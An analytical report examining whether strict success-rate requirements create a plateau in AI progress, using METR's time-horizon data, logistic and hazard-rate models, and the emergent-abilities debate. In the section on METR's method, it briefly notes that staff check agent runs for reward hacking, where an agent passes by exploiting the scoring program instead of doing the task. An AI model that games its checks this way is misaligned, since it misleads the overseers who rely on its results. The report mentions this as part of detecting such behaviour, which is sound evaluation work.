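# Do High Reliability Requirements Create a Plateau in AI Progress?

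## What the question asks: success rates, thresholds and plateaus

Whether an AI system can do hour-long tasks depends on how often its users need it to succeed. Suppose it completes 70 percent of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. That is enough for users who need success half the time, but not for those who need it 95 percent of the time. If the next two versions reach 80 and then 90 percent, a buyer who checks only whether each version clears 95 percent would record a failure every time, even though the system was steadily improving.

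This gap underlies a long-running dispute about the pace of AI progress. The best-known measurements come from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems on software tasks. They mostly concern performance at a 50 percent success rate, where progress has been exponential for years. Much paid work requires a higher rate. Some observers suspect that AI will stall before it reaches the rates employers need, while others think it will reach them, but later. The tests may also be unable to measure performance at such high rates, in which case any apparent stall would come from the tests themselves.

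### Success rates and thresholds

The success rate, or pass rate, is the share of attempts that succeed, averaged over a set of tasks. The per-task success probability is the chance that a system succeeds on one particular task over repeated attempts. The two are easy to confuse because a figure such as 70 percent could describe either. One system might solve seven tasks in ten every time and never solve the other three, while another might have a 70 percent chance on every task. Both have a success rate of 70 percent, but a user can find out which tasks the first system solves and rely on it for those. The second could fail at any task, though running it several times helps if someone can tell a good result from a bad one.

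Real systems fall in between. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. To reach a 95 percent success rate on such tasks, a successor would have to complete tasks that GPT-5 always failed and succeed more consistently on those with mixed results. These two kinds of improvement may come at different speeds.

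Reliability is a broader idea, meaning how dependably a system performs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows a scheme from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. It splits reliability into consistency (whether the system behaves the same way on repeated runs), robustness (whether it copes with a reworded instruction or a tool that times out), predictability (whether its stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how bad its failures are). A weak system can still be reliable if it does the few things it can do every time. The paper describes reliability as an "industry-wide plateau" because its composite reliability score barely moved, though success rates rose over the same period. METR often uses "reliability" to mean the success rate.

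An accuracy threshold is the success rate a system must reach to count as able to do a kind of task, such as 50, 80 or 95 percent. It is separate from the quality threshold, which is how good a single output must be to count as a success. METR's main paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), had to set quality thresholds because some of its tasks are scored on a sliding scale. For a group of machine-learning research problems, a run counted as a success if it matched the average score of people who had worked on the problem for seven to nine hours. A higher quality threshold would have lowered every system's success rate without any change in the systems.

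On open-ended work, the success rate can depend heavily on the quality threshold. For METR's November 2026 capability update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested models on tasks that call for judgment, including designing new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The success rate might have been well above zero if an evaluation only had to work, rather than be one the researchers would use.

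### Human working time as a measure of difficulty

A success rate means little without some measure of how hard the tasks are. METR uses the time a competent person needs to finish them. David Rein, a METR researcher, explained why in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026). An ordinary benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) covers a narrow band of difficulty. Models do badly on it at first, but their scores eventually approach the top and the benchmark stops being useful. Comparing a system from 2017 with one from 2025 therefore meant comparing results on different tests. Human time provides a single scale for all of them. In the suite that Kwa and colleagues used, the tasks range from picking out the shell script among four file names, which takes a person three seconds, to speeding up a trading simulator with custom graphics-chip code, which takes eight hours.

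METR ranks tasks by how long they take people, rather than by how few people can do them, because it wanted to factor out expertise and get closer to the number of steps a task involves. Rein objects to ranking by how few people can do a task because models already solve olympiad mathematics that hardly anyone can solve, yet have stumbled over errands not much harder than booking a flight. Filan reasonably worried that time can understate real differences in difficulty. For example, someone who knows how to solve a simple differential equation may do it as quickly as most people multiply two two-digit numbers. Rein agreed that the matter is open.

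METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. These people start without background knowledge of the project, like a new hire or a freelancer. A task's length in hours is the time they take, and AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

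An AI system's success rate falls as tasks take humans longer to complete. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that success rates on the shortest tasks were already close to 100 percent in early 2025. The rate falls roughly with the logarithm of task length, so going from ten minutes to twenty lowers it about as much as going from one hour to two. METR fits each system with an S-shaped curve that starts near 100 percent, drops through the middle and levels off near zero. A better system's curve sits further to the right.

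The time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which that curve crosses a chosen success rate. A system with a 50 percent horizon of two hours should succeed on about half of two-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon is the shorter task length at which it should succeed about 80 percent of the time. Neither figure measures how long the system can work on its own.

The time a task takes humans is an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI, which directly affects comparisons between thresholds. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It finds that difficulty for AI hardly rises as tasks lengthen from two minutes to thirty, but rises steadily outside that range. A small gain in ability can therefore raise a horizon from three minutes to thirty, while the next tenfold increase,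 to five hours, requires a much larger gain. Because a system's 95 percent horizon is far shorter than its 50 percent horizon, the two fall at different task lengths at any given date and could grow at different speeds for that reason alone.

### What "plateau" can mean

People use the word "plateau" for at least four patterns, and evidence for one often isn't evidence for another. The table illustrates three of them with invented time horizons, in minutes of human work, for a line of AI systems over four years.

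| Year | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent horizon, delay | 95 percent horizon, slowdown | 95 percent horizon, ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 120 | 6 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 240 | 12 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 480 | 24 | 10 | 6 |
| 4 | 960 | 48 | 15 | 6 |

In a delay, systems meet the stricter threshold later but improve just as fast by that measure. Both horizons double every year, and the 95 percent horizon is always a twentieth of the 50 percent horizon, so they form parallel lines on a logarithmic scale. The 95 percent horizon reaches an hour a little more than four years after the 50 percent horizon does. Those years would feel like a plateau to anyone waiting for dependable hour-long work, even though the systems kept improving and the arrival date was predictable from the start.

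A slowdown means that progress is slower at the strict threshold than at the loose one. The lines on the chart spread apart as the ratio between the two horizons grows from 20 at the start to 64 in year four. To show this, a researcher needs both horizons for the same systems on the same tasks, over enough releases to distinguish a widening gap from noise.

With a ceiling, the success rate stops rising at some level below the threshold. Success on hour-long tasks might rise from 70 to 90 percent and stay there no matter how many new versions appear, while the 50 percent horizon keeps lengthening. Only this pattern is a plateau in the full sense, and it is the hardest to establish, because the success rate has to stay flat through several generations of systems on a test that leaves room for a higher score.

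That last condition often fails because of saturation, which is the flattening of a benchmark score when few solvable items are left. Some items in almost any test are broken or unfair, which puts what Rein calls a "noise ceiling" on the score. In a note on the limits of its own method, METR (2026) explained that if faulty tasks held every system's score to 98 percent, the estimated 99 percent horizon of every system would be zero, however good the systems were. The test's makers can distinguish saturation from a real ceiling by repairing the faulty items and adding harder ones, which removes only saturation.

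A different problem is that measurements become imprecise when a benchmark runs out of hard tasks. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributed the wide interval to a nearly saturated benchmark. METR's update that November added much longer tasks.

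### The claim and the reply

In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Ho (2025) made an early and careful argument that strict reliability requirements change how AI progress should be judged. Ho asked why people were still writing their own emails if AI could do hour-long tasks. The essay gives three reasons: the length of task AI can complete differs enormously between kinds of work, real tasks come with context that an AI lacks, and real tasks often need a success rate of 95 percent or more. Ho gives self-driving cars as the classic case of the third.

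Ho then estimated how much the time horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. Going from 50 to 80 percent raises the odds of success from one to one to four to one, and in METR's data the horizon shrinks by about the same factor, from an hour to 15 minutes. At 99 percent the odds are 99 to one, which would leave a horizon of less than a minute. (The same rule gives about three minutes at 95 percent, the starting point in the table above.) Ho called this a naive extrapolation and acknowledged that METR's data are too limited for such extreme rates.

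Ho also conceded that it is unclear "what the 'right' accuracy should be in general", which makes the argument "less forceful". People do not meet 95 percent on these tasks either. METR's human testers succeeded almost always on four-second tasks but only about half the time on hour-long ones. Ho discounts that comparison to some extent, since many of the testers lacked the right expertise or gave up early, and the pay scheme rewarded quick guesses. Even so, a 95 percent threshold has to be justified for each job. METR acknowledges in its note on limitations that some tasks, where failure has serious consequences and is hard to detect, need success rates of 98 percent or more before they are worth automating.

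Ho's essay does not imply that progress is slower at a 95 percent success rate. Ho took METR's doubling time seriously and thought it more informative than the current horizon, so the essay describes a delay in the sense used above.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, went further in May 2026, just after METR published a result of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. Some commentators said that the model had broken the chart by solving nearly everything on it. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus replied that this was true only at a 50 percent success rate, which is "a low bar". The same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80 percent, and more at 95. Marcus added that nobody has data at 95 or 99 percent, so nobody knows whether the curves will keep going there.

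The point about headroom is sound. But Marcus also notes that METR's 80 percent chart has the same general shape as the 50 percent one, only lower, which again amounts to a delay. Above 80 percent, the argument relies on missing data, which leaves a slowdown or a ceiling possible but isn't evidence for either. Marcus's other warning, that a baby who doubles in weight in four months will not keep doubling until college, applies to exponential trends at any threshold.

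A newer version of the case, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), does claim a difference in speed. It compares forecasts based on benchmarks with OpenAI's figures for research work inside the company. At 80 percent success, the benchmark-based estimate was 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon, and from June to October 2026 the internal horizon grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. This seriously challenges the forecasts, but it does not isolate the effect of a threshold. Naam holds the success rate at 80 percent and changes the tasks, so the whole gap could exist because the internal work is messier.

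METR, by contrast, expects the true horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to its 50 and 80 percent horizons, which have grown at very similar speeds. On this view, a stricter threshold shortens the horizon but doesn't slow its growth.

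## Theory: what a threshold does to a rising success rate

A stricter success threshold slows the horizon's growth only if the shape of the success curve changes from one system to the next. This follows from some algebra, and it resolves most of a puzzle Ududec raises in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a conference talk on METR's data. The puzzle is why horizons at strict success rates should grow as fast as horizons at loose ones, when succeeding 80 percent of the time seems much harder than succeeding half the time. A true ceiling requires a share of failures that persists however capable the systems become.

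### From the success curve to the horizon

METR's S-shaped curve becomes a straight line if success is expressed in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate. Log-odds are 0 at a success rate of 50 percent, 1.4 at 80 percent, 2.9 at 95 percent and 4.6 at 99 percent. The curve assumes that they fall by a fixed amount each time the task length doubles:

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(T)

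Here T is the task length in minutes of human work, a is the system's log-odds on one-minute tasks, and b is the slope, the amount of log-odds lost per doubling. To find the horizon at a required success rate q, put the log-odds of q (written logit q) on the left and solve for T:

T_q = 2^((a − logit q) / b)

Since logit q is zero at 50 percent, T_50 is 2^(a/b), and dividing one horizon by the other gives

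T_q / T_50 = 2^(−logit q / b)

The ability term a has dropped out, so the ratio between the two horizons depends only on the slope.

Suppose a system's 80 percent horizon is a fifth of its 50 percent horizon. Then b is about 0.6, so each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by 1.8. The 95 percent horizon is about 1/30 of the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon is 1/207 of it. If the system completes half of four-hour tasks, it should complete eight-minute tasks 95 percent of the time and 70-second tasks 99 percent of the time. If a successor has a higher a and the same b, and completes half of eight-hour tasks, its 95 percent horizon is 16 minutes and its 99 percent horizon is 140 seconds. Every horizon has doubled, so the stricter threshold only delays when systems reach a given task length.

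METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the same relation in a slightly different form, T_q = h(1/q − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50 percent horizon and β is b divided by ln 2. METR normally estimates a separate slope for each system, but when it tested alternatives, a single shared slope gave the best predictions for families of tasks left out of the fit. This supports a fixed b, but not strongly, because estimates for individual systems are noisy enough that a shared slope could predict better even if the true slopes differed somewhat.

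If b falls from one generation to the next, the strict horizon grows more slowly than the 50 percent horizon. In the slowdown column of the earlier table, the 95 percent horizon fell from 1/20 of the 50 percent horizon to 1/64 over four years. On a logistic curve, that requires b to fall from 0.68 to 0.49, which would also take the 80 percent horizon from about a quarter of the 50 percent horizon to a seventh. So as long as the curve stays logistic, a serious slowdown at 95 percent should also be visible at 80 percent, where there is much more data. If b rises, the strict horizons catch up.

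The essay *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* extrapolated a noisy trend in the slope to suggest that the time horizon could become infinite on a finite date. In the formula, this happens if b shrinks to zero, but only for success rates that the system already reaches on one-minute tasks. Horizons at higher success rates would fall to zero. The author cautioned that it probably makes more sense to extrapolate the horizon itself than the slope.

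Part of the slope arises because tasks that take humans the same time can differ in difficulty for AI. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a model that allows for this and found that a task one standard deviation harder than average was as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. An 80 percent horizon can therefore mean either the length at which a system has an 80 percent chance of succeeding on a task of average difficulty, or the length at which it succeeds on 80 percent of all tasks of that length. The two agree at 50 percent, but at 80 percent the second is roughly a tenth as long in Moss's model, because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones can raise it.

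METR's staff replied that their curves are already closer to the second meaning, because they pool all tasks of a given length and the spread in difficulty flattens the curve. A flat slope can therefore result from uneven ability, without any random lapses. The choice of meaning also affects forecast dates less than horizon levels, because both horizons grow at the same rate. Moss found that it moved forecasts for a very distant milestone by about 0.9 years on one assumed trend and 1.7 years on another.

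### The constant hazard model

The logistic curve describes how success falls with task length without giving a reason for it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a reason from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last before they fail. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task's human length. This would happen if tasks were long chains of steps, every step had to succeed, and each carried the same independent risk. The success rate would then decay exponentially, like a radioactive sample:

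p = 2^(−T / T_50)

The 50 percent horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work.

Setting p equal to q and taking logarithms gives the horizon at any threshold:

T_q / T_50 = ln q / ln 0.5

This curve has no slope to estimate, so the ratio between its horizons is the same for every system. The table compares it with a logistic curve whose 80 percent horizon is a fifth of its 50 percent horizon. The delay is the number of months between the 50 percent horizon reaching a given length and the stricter horizon reaching it. It equals the number of doublings needed to close the gap multiplied by the doubling time.

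| Required success rate | Constant hazard: share of 50 percent horizon | Delay if horizons double every 7 / 3.6 months | Logistic: share of 50 percent horizon | Delay if horizons double every 7 / 3.6 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 percent | 1/3 | 11 / 6 months | 1/5 | 16 / 8 months |
| 90 percent | 1/7 | 19 / 10 months | 1/13 | 26 / 13 months |
| 95 percent | 1/13.5 | 26 / 14 months | 1/30 | 35 / 18 months |
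| 99 percent | 1/69 | 43 / 22 months | 1/207 | 54 / 28 months |
| 99.9 percent | 1/693 | 66 / 34 months | 1/3,040 | 81 / 42 months |

METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months. The shorter figure is closer to the recent pace, since METR reported in January 2026 that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months. On these assumptions, a 95 percent requirement adds a delay of one to three years. Under a constant hazard, each further "nine" of reliability (from 99 to 99.9 percent, for example) requires another 3.3 doublings, which take two years at the slower pace and one year at the faster.

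Ududec's puzzle also has an answer in this model. If the risk per minute halves every seven months, the horizon at every threshold doubles every seven months. The general condition for a common doubling time is that improvement stretches the whole success curve along the time axis without changing its shape. Ududec's own model makes weaker assumptions than Ord's. It treats the probability of success as the product of the chances of getting each step right given that the earlier ones went well, so steps can differ and depend on one another. The horizons then need not share a doubling time, because later systems might improve more on some steps than on others.

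Ord fitted exponential curves to six of the agents in METR's data and judged that they fit roughly as well as the logistic curves did. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, the exponential curve predicts an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes. METR had measured 15 minutes, which is within the margin of error. *BRIDGE* (2026), a method for estimating human task times from AI results, also put the 80 percent horizon at about a third of the 50 percent horizon. Human testers did better on long tasks than the exponential curve predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would put them at 6 percent on 12-hour tasks, but they still succeeded more than 20 percent of the time.

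Ord has since concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the simpler constant-hazard model is probably wrong. He was persuaded by the consistency of the results in Hamilton (2026), which refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. This curve adds a shape parameter, κ, for whether the risk of failure rises or falls as a task goes on. The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls if κ is below 1. Every AI system had a κ below 1, with the leading ones between 0.6 and 0.9, and humans had a κ of about 0.37.

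With a Weibull curve, the horizon ratio becomes (ln q / ln 0.5)^(1/κ), and strict thresholds cause longer delays. At a κ of 0.6, the 95 percent horizon is only 1/77 of the 50 percent horizon, and the delay is 44 months at the slower pace or 23 at the faster. With the human value of κ, a tester with a 50 percent horizon of an hour and a half would have a 95 percent horizon of about five seconds. Taken literally, this means people do better relative to AI systems when tasks are long and success is rare, and worse when the threshold is strict.

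Whether the delay grows depends on whether κ changes between systems, just as it depends on b in the logistic case. Hamilton found no correlation between κ and model size, and Ord saw little change in κ as models improved. The improvement was in the curve's other parameter, which sets its scale. This again implies a delay, although Hamilton warns that the estimates rest on limited data, especially for the early models.

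Nobody yet knows how long the delay would be at 99 percent success, and Ord concludes that horizons at that level are "deeply uncertain". In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull and logistic curves each fitted better for seven models. The curves nearly match between 20 and 80 percent success but then diverge, and Ord reports that the 99 percent horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic. That gap is more than four doublings, or about two and a half years at the slower doubling rate.

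A κ below 1 also doesn't show that an agent becomes more dependable as it works through a task. Ord noted in a footnote to his first paper that some tasks may carry more risk per minute than others. The average success rate across such a mixture falls more slowly than any exponential curve, because the long tasks that agents still complete are mostly the low-risk ones. Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that any logistic curve whose 80 percent horizon is at most a quarter of its 50 percent horizon could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, with only the rate differing between them. When Zhao simulated data of this kind, the Weibull fit gave a κ of 0.53, even though no task's hazard fell.

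Repeated runs can help distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose each task has a constant hazard and long tasks are no riskier per minute than short ones. Then the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed equals the success rate of single runs on tasks twice as long. If failures are concentrated in high-risk tasks, a user who needs 95 percent reliability and is able to recognise those tasks can assign them to people and rely on the system for much longer work than its average 95 percent horizon.

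### Steady progress that looks like a plateau

The analysis so far has fixed the threshold and varied the task length. Most benchmarks and employers instead fix the kind of task and track the success rate as new systems arrive. That rate can flatten near 100 percent even when AI progress has not slowed.

Take hour-long tasks and the logistic curve with a slope of 0.6. Each doubling of the horizon adds 0.6 to the log-odds of success, every time. The success rate climbs quickly at first and then barely moves:

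| Doublings of the horizon | Success rate | Gain in points | Success rate if 6 percent of attempts always fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50.0 | | 47.0 |
| 1 | 64.5 | 14.5 | 60.6 |
| 2 | 76.7 | 12.2 | 72.1 |
| 3 | 85.7 | 9.0 | 80.6 |
| 4 | 91.6 | 5.9 | 86.1 |
| 5 | 95.2 | 3.6 | 89.5 |
| 6 | 97.3 | 2.1 | 91.5 |
| 7 | 98.5 | 1.2 | 92.6 |
| 8 | 99.2 | 0.7 | 93.2 |

In the second column, the gain per doubling shrinks from 14.5 points to less than one because a small rise in log-odds changes the success rate by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), the success rate times the failure rate. This product is 0.25 at 50 percent and 0.0475 at 95 percent, so the same small rise in log-odds adds about a fifth as many points at 95 percent. Even at the high end of the table, though, each doubling removes a little under half of the remaining failures, which may be what matters to an employer who pays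 to fix them.

A shrinking gain in percentage points is therefore weak evidence of a plateau. Log-odds are a better test because they rise in a straight line if the system keeps improving as the logistic curve assumes, and flatten if something is limiting the success rate.

### Error floors and true ceilings

The last column of the table shows the success rate under a real ceiling, assuming that 6 percent of attempts fail for reasons that better systems don't remove. For example, the instructions may omit something that no amount of skill can recover, or the agent may make random slips at a constant rate. Faulty test items have the same effect, but they are a problem with the test rather than the system. The success rate is then the logistic curve multiplied by a cap, c, which is 0.94 here. It approaches 94 percent and never reaches 95, while the 50 percent horizon keeps doubling as before.

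In METR's notation, the horizon under a cap is

T_q = h(c/q − 1)^(1/β)

where h is now the length at which the uncapped curve crosses 50 percent. The expression has a positive value only if c is greater than q. If the cap is below the required rate, the term in brackets is negative and the horizon does not exist, even for tasks that take a second.

If the cap is slightly above the threshold, with c at 96 percent and the slope used above, the 95 percent horizon is about 1/180 of the 50 percent horizon, compared with 1/30 without a cap. That is a much longer delay, but the ratio is constant, so the two horizons still double together. A fixed cap therefore causes a delay if it is above the threshold and a permanent ceiling if it is below. If the cap rises over successive generations, from 94 to 96 to 98 percent, the 95 percent horizon stays at zero for years and then grows faster than the 50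 percent horizon for a while. During the years at zero, someone tracking only the 95 percent horizon could not tell whether the ceiling was permanent.

METR noticed that systems occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, where the ordinary logistic curve predicts almost certain success. One of its alternative models therefore included an error floor, capping success at 99.5 percent. METR based this figure loosely on research showing that people fail trivial tasks about once in every 100 to 200 attempts. The capped model did about as well as the uncapped one on held-out tasks. Under a 99.5 percent cap, systems could still meet a 95 percent requirement but not a 99.9 percent one.

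Ignoring such lapses distorts the rest of the curve. In an experiment, METR changed every Claude Opus 4.6 failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The model's estimated 80 percent horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the edited results were strictly better. The fitted curve could be steeper because it no longer had to accommodate failures on short tasks. As more of the tasks become easy for AI systems, a constant rate of small lapses could keep flattening the fitted slope, which would look like a slowdown at strict thresholds.

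The available data also do little to locate a cap. In a comment on the LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot*, a reader fitted METR's results with a curve whose cap was free to vary. The curve levelled off at 70 percent when the shortest tasks were left out, and at an impossible success rate of slightly above 100 percent when they were included. This was a quick refit, and the reader warned that the code had received little checking. Even if the code is correct, the result depends too heavily on whether the shortest tasks are included to settle whether a cap exists below 95 percent.

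### The dispute over emergent abilities

An earlier debate among researchers about thresholds and distorted progress concerned sudden jumps rather than plateaus. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) drew attention to abilities that were missing in smaller language models and present in larger ones. On some tasks, performance stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply. This worried AI safety researchers, because a dangerous ability might also arrive without warning.

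Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring could be responsible for sudden jumps in measured ability. Their example is arithmetic scored as correct only if every digit is right. If a model gets each of L digits right with probability p, independently, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^L. For a five-digit answer, raising p from 50 to 80 percent raises the score from 3 to 33 percent. At 90 percent per digit the score is 59 percent, and at 99 percent it is 95 percent. Over the same values of p, the expected number of wrong digits, L(1 − p), falls from 2.5 to 1, then to 0.5 and 0.05, without a jump.

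The effect is stronger for longer answers. A model that is right 99 percent of the time on each step completes only 37 percent of 100-step chains, and it needs 99.95 percent accuracy per step to complete 95 percent of them. The arithmetic is the same as in Ord's constant hazard model, with digits in place of minutes.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the larger models seemed to acquire these skills abruptly. When the researchers scored the same outputs by how many digits needed correcting, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, they found that even the small models were above chance, at rates too low for a small test to detect. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for more than 92 percent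 of the claimed emergent abilities. One required an exact match with the correct answer, and the other required ranking the right option first. The researchers also produced an apparent jump in image models by scoring them with a suitable threshold.

The argument does not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plotted results against pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain point. The same turning point remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the probability the model gave to the correct option. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that jumps persist on tasks such as modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic script. It also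 criticises the statistic Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect emergence. Four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent would fall below that statistic's cut-off, though most people would call the last step a jump.

Recent textbooks treat the matter as a caution about measurement. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that the suddenness of emergent abilities is contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest form of the problem, in which a score rises steadily with the logarithm of a model's scale but a test records only whether the score has passed a fixed value. Every model fails the test until the score passes that value, and every larger model passes. The buyer who checks only whether each version clears 95 percent is running this test. But some jumps survive a change of scoring rule, as the replies to Schaeffer and colleagues showed, so some plateaus might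 as well. Rescoring the same results on a continuous measure would show whether they do.

### Bounded and unbounded measures of the same progress

A success rate can't exceed 100 percent, while a time horizon has no upper limit. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examines the consequences of this difference. It is about whether developers with small budgets will catch up with the largest developers, but its mathematics applies equally to a threshold.

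One argument combines the p^L model with the empirical finding that a language model's loss falls as a power of its training compute, C. When error rates are small, the error rate ε on a task of fixed length then also falls as a power of compute, so log(1/ε) rises linearly with log C. This quantity is proportional to the number of nines of reliability, whose growth engineers sometimes call the "march of nines". It has no upper limit, although the success rate cannot exceed 100%.

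Fogelson and colleagues calculate that, under a standard scaling law, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. In the same model, the horizon at any fixed success rate is inversely proportional to the error per step, so doubling the horizon would also take about 90 times the compute. Nobody has increased training compute 90-fold every few months, so this law can't by itself account for the growth that METR has measured. But it does imply that meeting a stricter threshold and completing a longer task both require a lower error rate per step. If that rate keeps falling, reliability and task length both keep improving.

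Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the contrast with two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each stretch. This engineer will eventually find it hard to tell one new model from the next, because the success rate in each stretch will be close to 100 percent. The other wants the agent to complete increasingly long tasks at a tolerable error rate, and will keep noticing improvements. In a stylised projection based on METR's trend, the largest developers' lead over a slower-moving rival keeps growing when measured in time horizons, but widens and then closes when measured by success rates on four-minute, one-hour or four-hour tasks.

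The first engineer sees a kind of plateau, but only after the model has passed the required success rate. The complaint about strict reliability requirements is that progress stops before the model reaches that rate. The 100 percent limit on success rates cannot cause that by itself, because if the error rate falls steadily toward zero, the success rate eventually passes every threshold below 100 percent.

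## Benchmark evidence: task lengths at 50 and 80 percent success

If strict requirements slow progress, the 80 percent horizon should double more slowly than the 50 percent horizon. In METR's first paper on time horizons, Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 207 days at 50 percent and 204 days at 80 percent, which are effectively the same, given the precision of such data. This benchmark result bears most directly on the plateau claim, but how much it proves depends on how METR estimates the two doubling times.

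### How METR arrives at the two horizons

The original study used 170 tasks from three suites. The shortest are 66 single-step actions that take a software developer between one and 30 seconds. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take from a minute to 30 hours. The remaining seven are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, all rated at eight hours. A program scores every task, so no one has to judge the answers.

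People then made timed attempts at the tasks. METR used more than 800 of these attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the single-step actions and 286 of 558 attempts at the two suites of longer tasks. For 21 tasks, METR relied on its researchers' estimates of how long a person would need.

Next, AI agents attempt the same tasks. An agent is a model combined with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and passes the results back to it. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task, and METR now runs each one six times. Its staff check the runs for reward hacking, where an agent gets a passing score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. They also check that the agent had a large enough text budget.

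METR then fits the logistic curve from the previous section to each model's results, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks. It reads both horizons off this curve, so the 80 percent figure needs no further runs.

GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes. Those two points imply a slope (METR's β) of about 0.8. The same curve predicts that GPT-5 succeeds on about 66 percent of one-hour tasks and 26 percent of eight-hour tasks.

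Both horizons come from one curve, but their doubling times didn't have to agree. Kwa and colleagues let β differ from model to model, so the 80 percent horizon could have grown more slowly than the 50 percent horizon. A single β for every model would have fixed the ratio between the horizons and forced their doubling times to match. Exponential growth isn't built in either, because the fit, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, doesn't use the models' release dates.

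### The comparison in the original paper

Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of 12 leading models, released between 2019 and 2025, against their release dates. The 95 percent confidence interval for the doubling time of the 50 percent horizon ran from 166 to 240 days, so a three-day difference in doubling time is well within the uncertainty. The 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50 percent horizons.

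This pattern fits a delay of roughly 13 to 17 months at that pace, since a gap of four to six times is 2 to 2.6 doublings. The result is evidence against a slowdown between 50 and 80 percent success, and against a ceiling below 80 percent. If progress had followed the slowdown column in this report's first table, the 80 percent horizon would have taken about 260 days to double.

However, a ceiling at 90 percent success could have gone unnoticed, because a fixed cap above 80 percent doesn't change how fast the 80 percent horizon doubles.

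The early part of the 80 percent trend is also less certain than it looks. GPT-2, the oldest model in the study, had a 50 percent horizon of two seconds. If its 80 percent horizon was four to six times shorter, it was half a second or less, but the shortest task in the suite takes one second. That end of the trend therefore depends on the assumed shape of the curve, because the suite has no tasks short enough to check it.

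Growth rates are still easier to trust than the horizons themselves. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for AI, so an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon together and leaves the trend much the same. Uncertainty about how long the tasks take people also affects the horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with that uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could be wrong too if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

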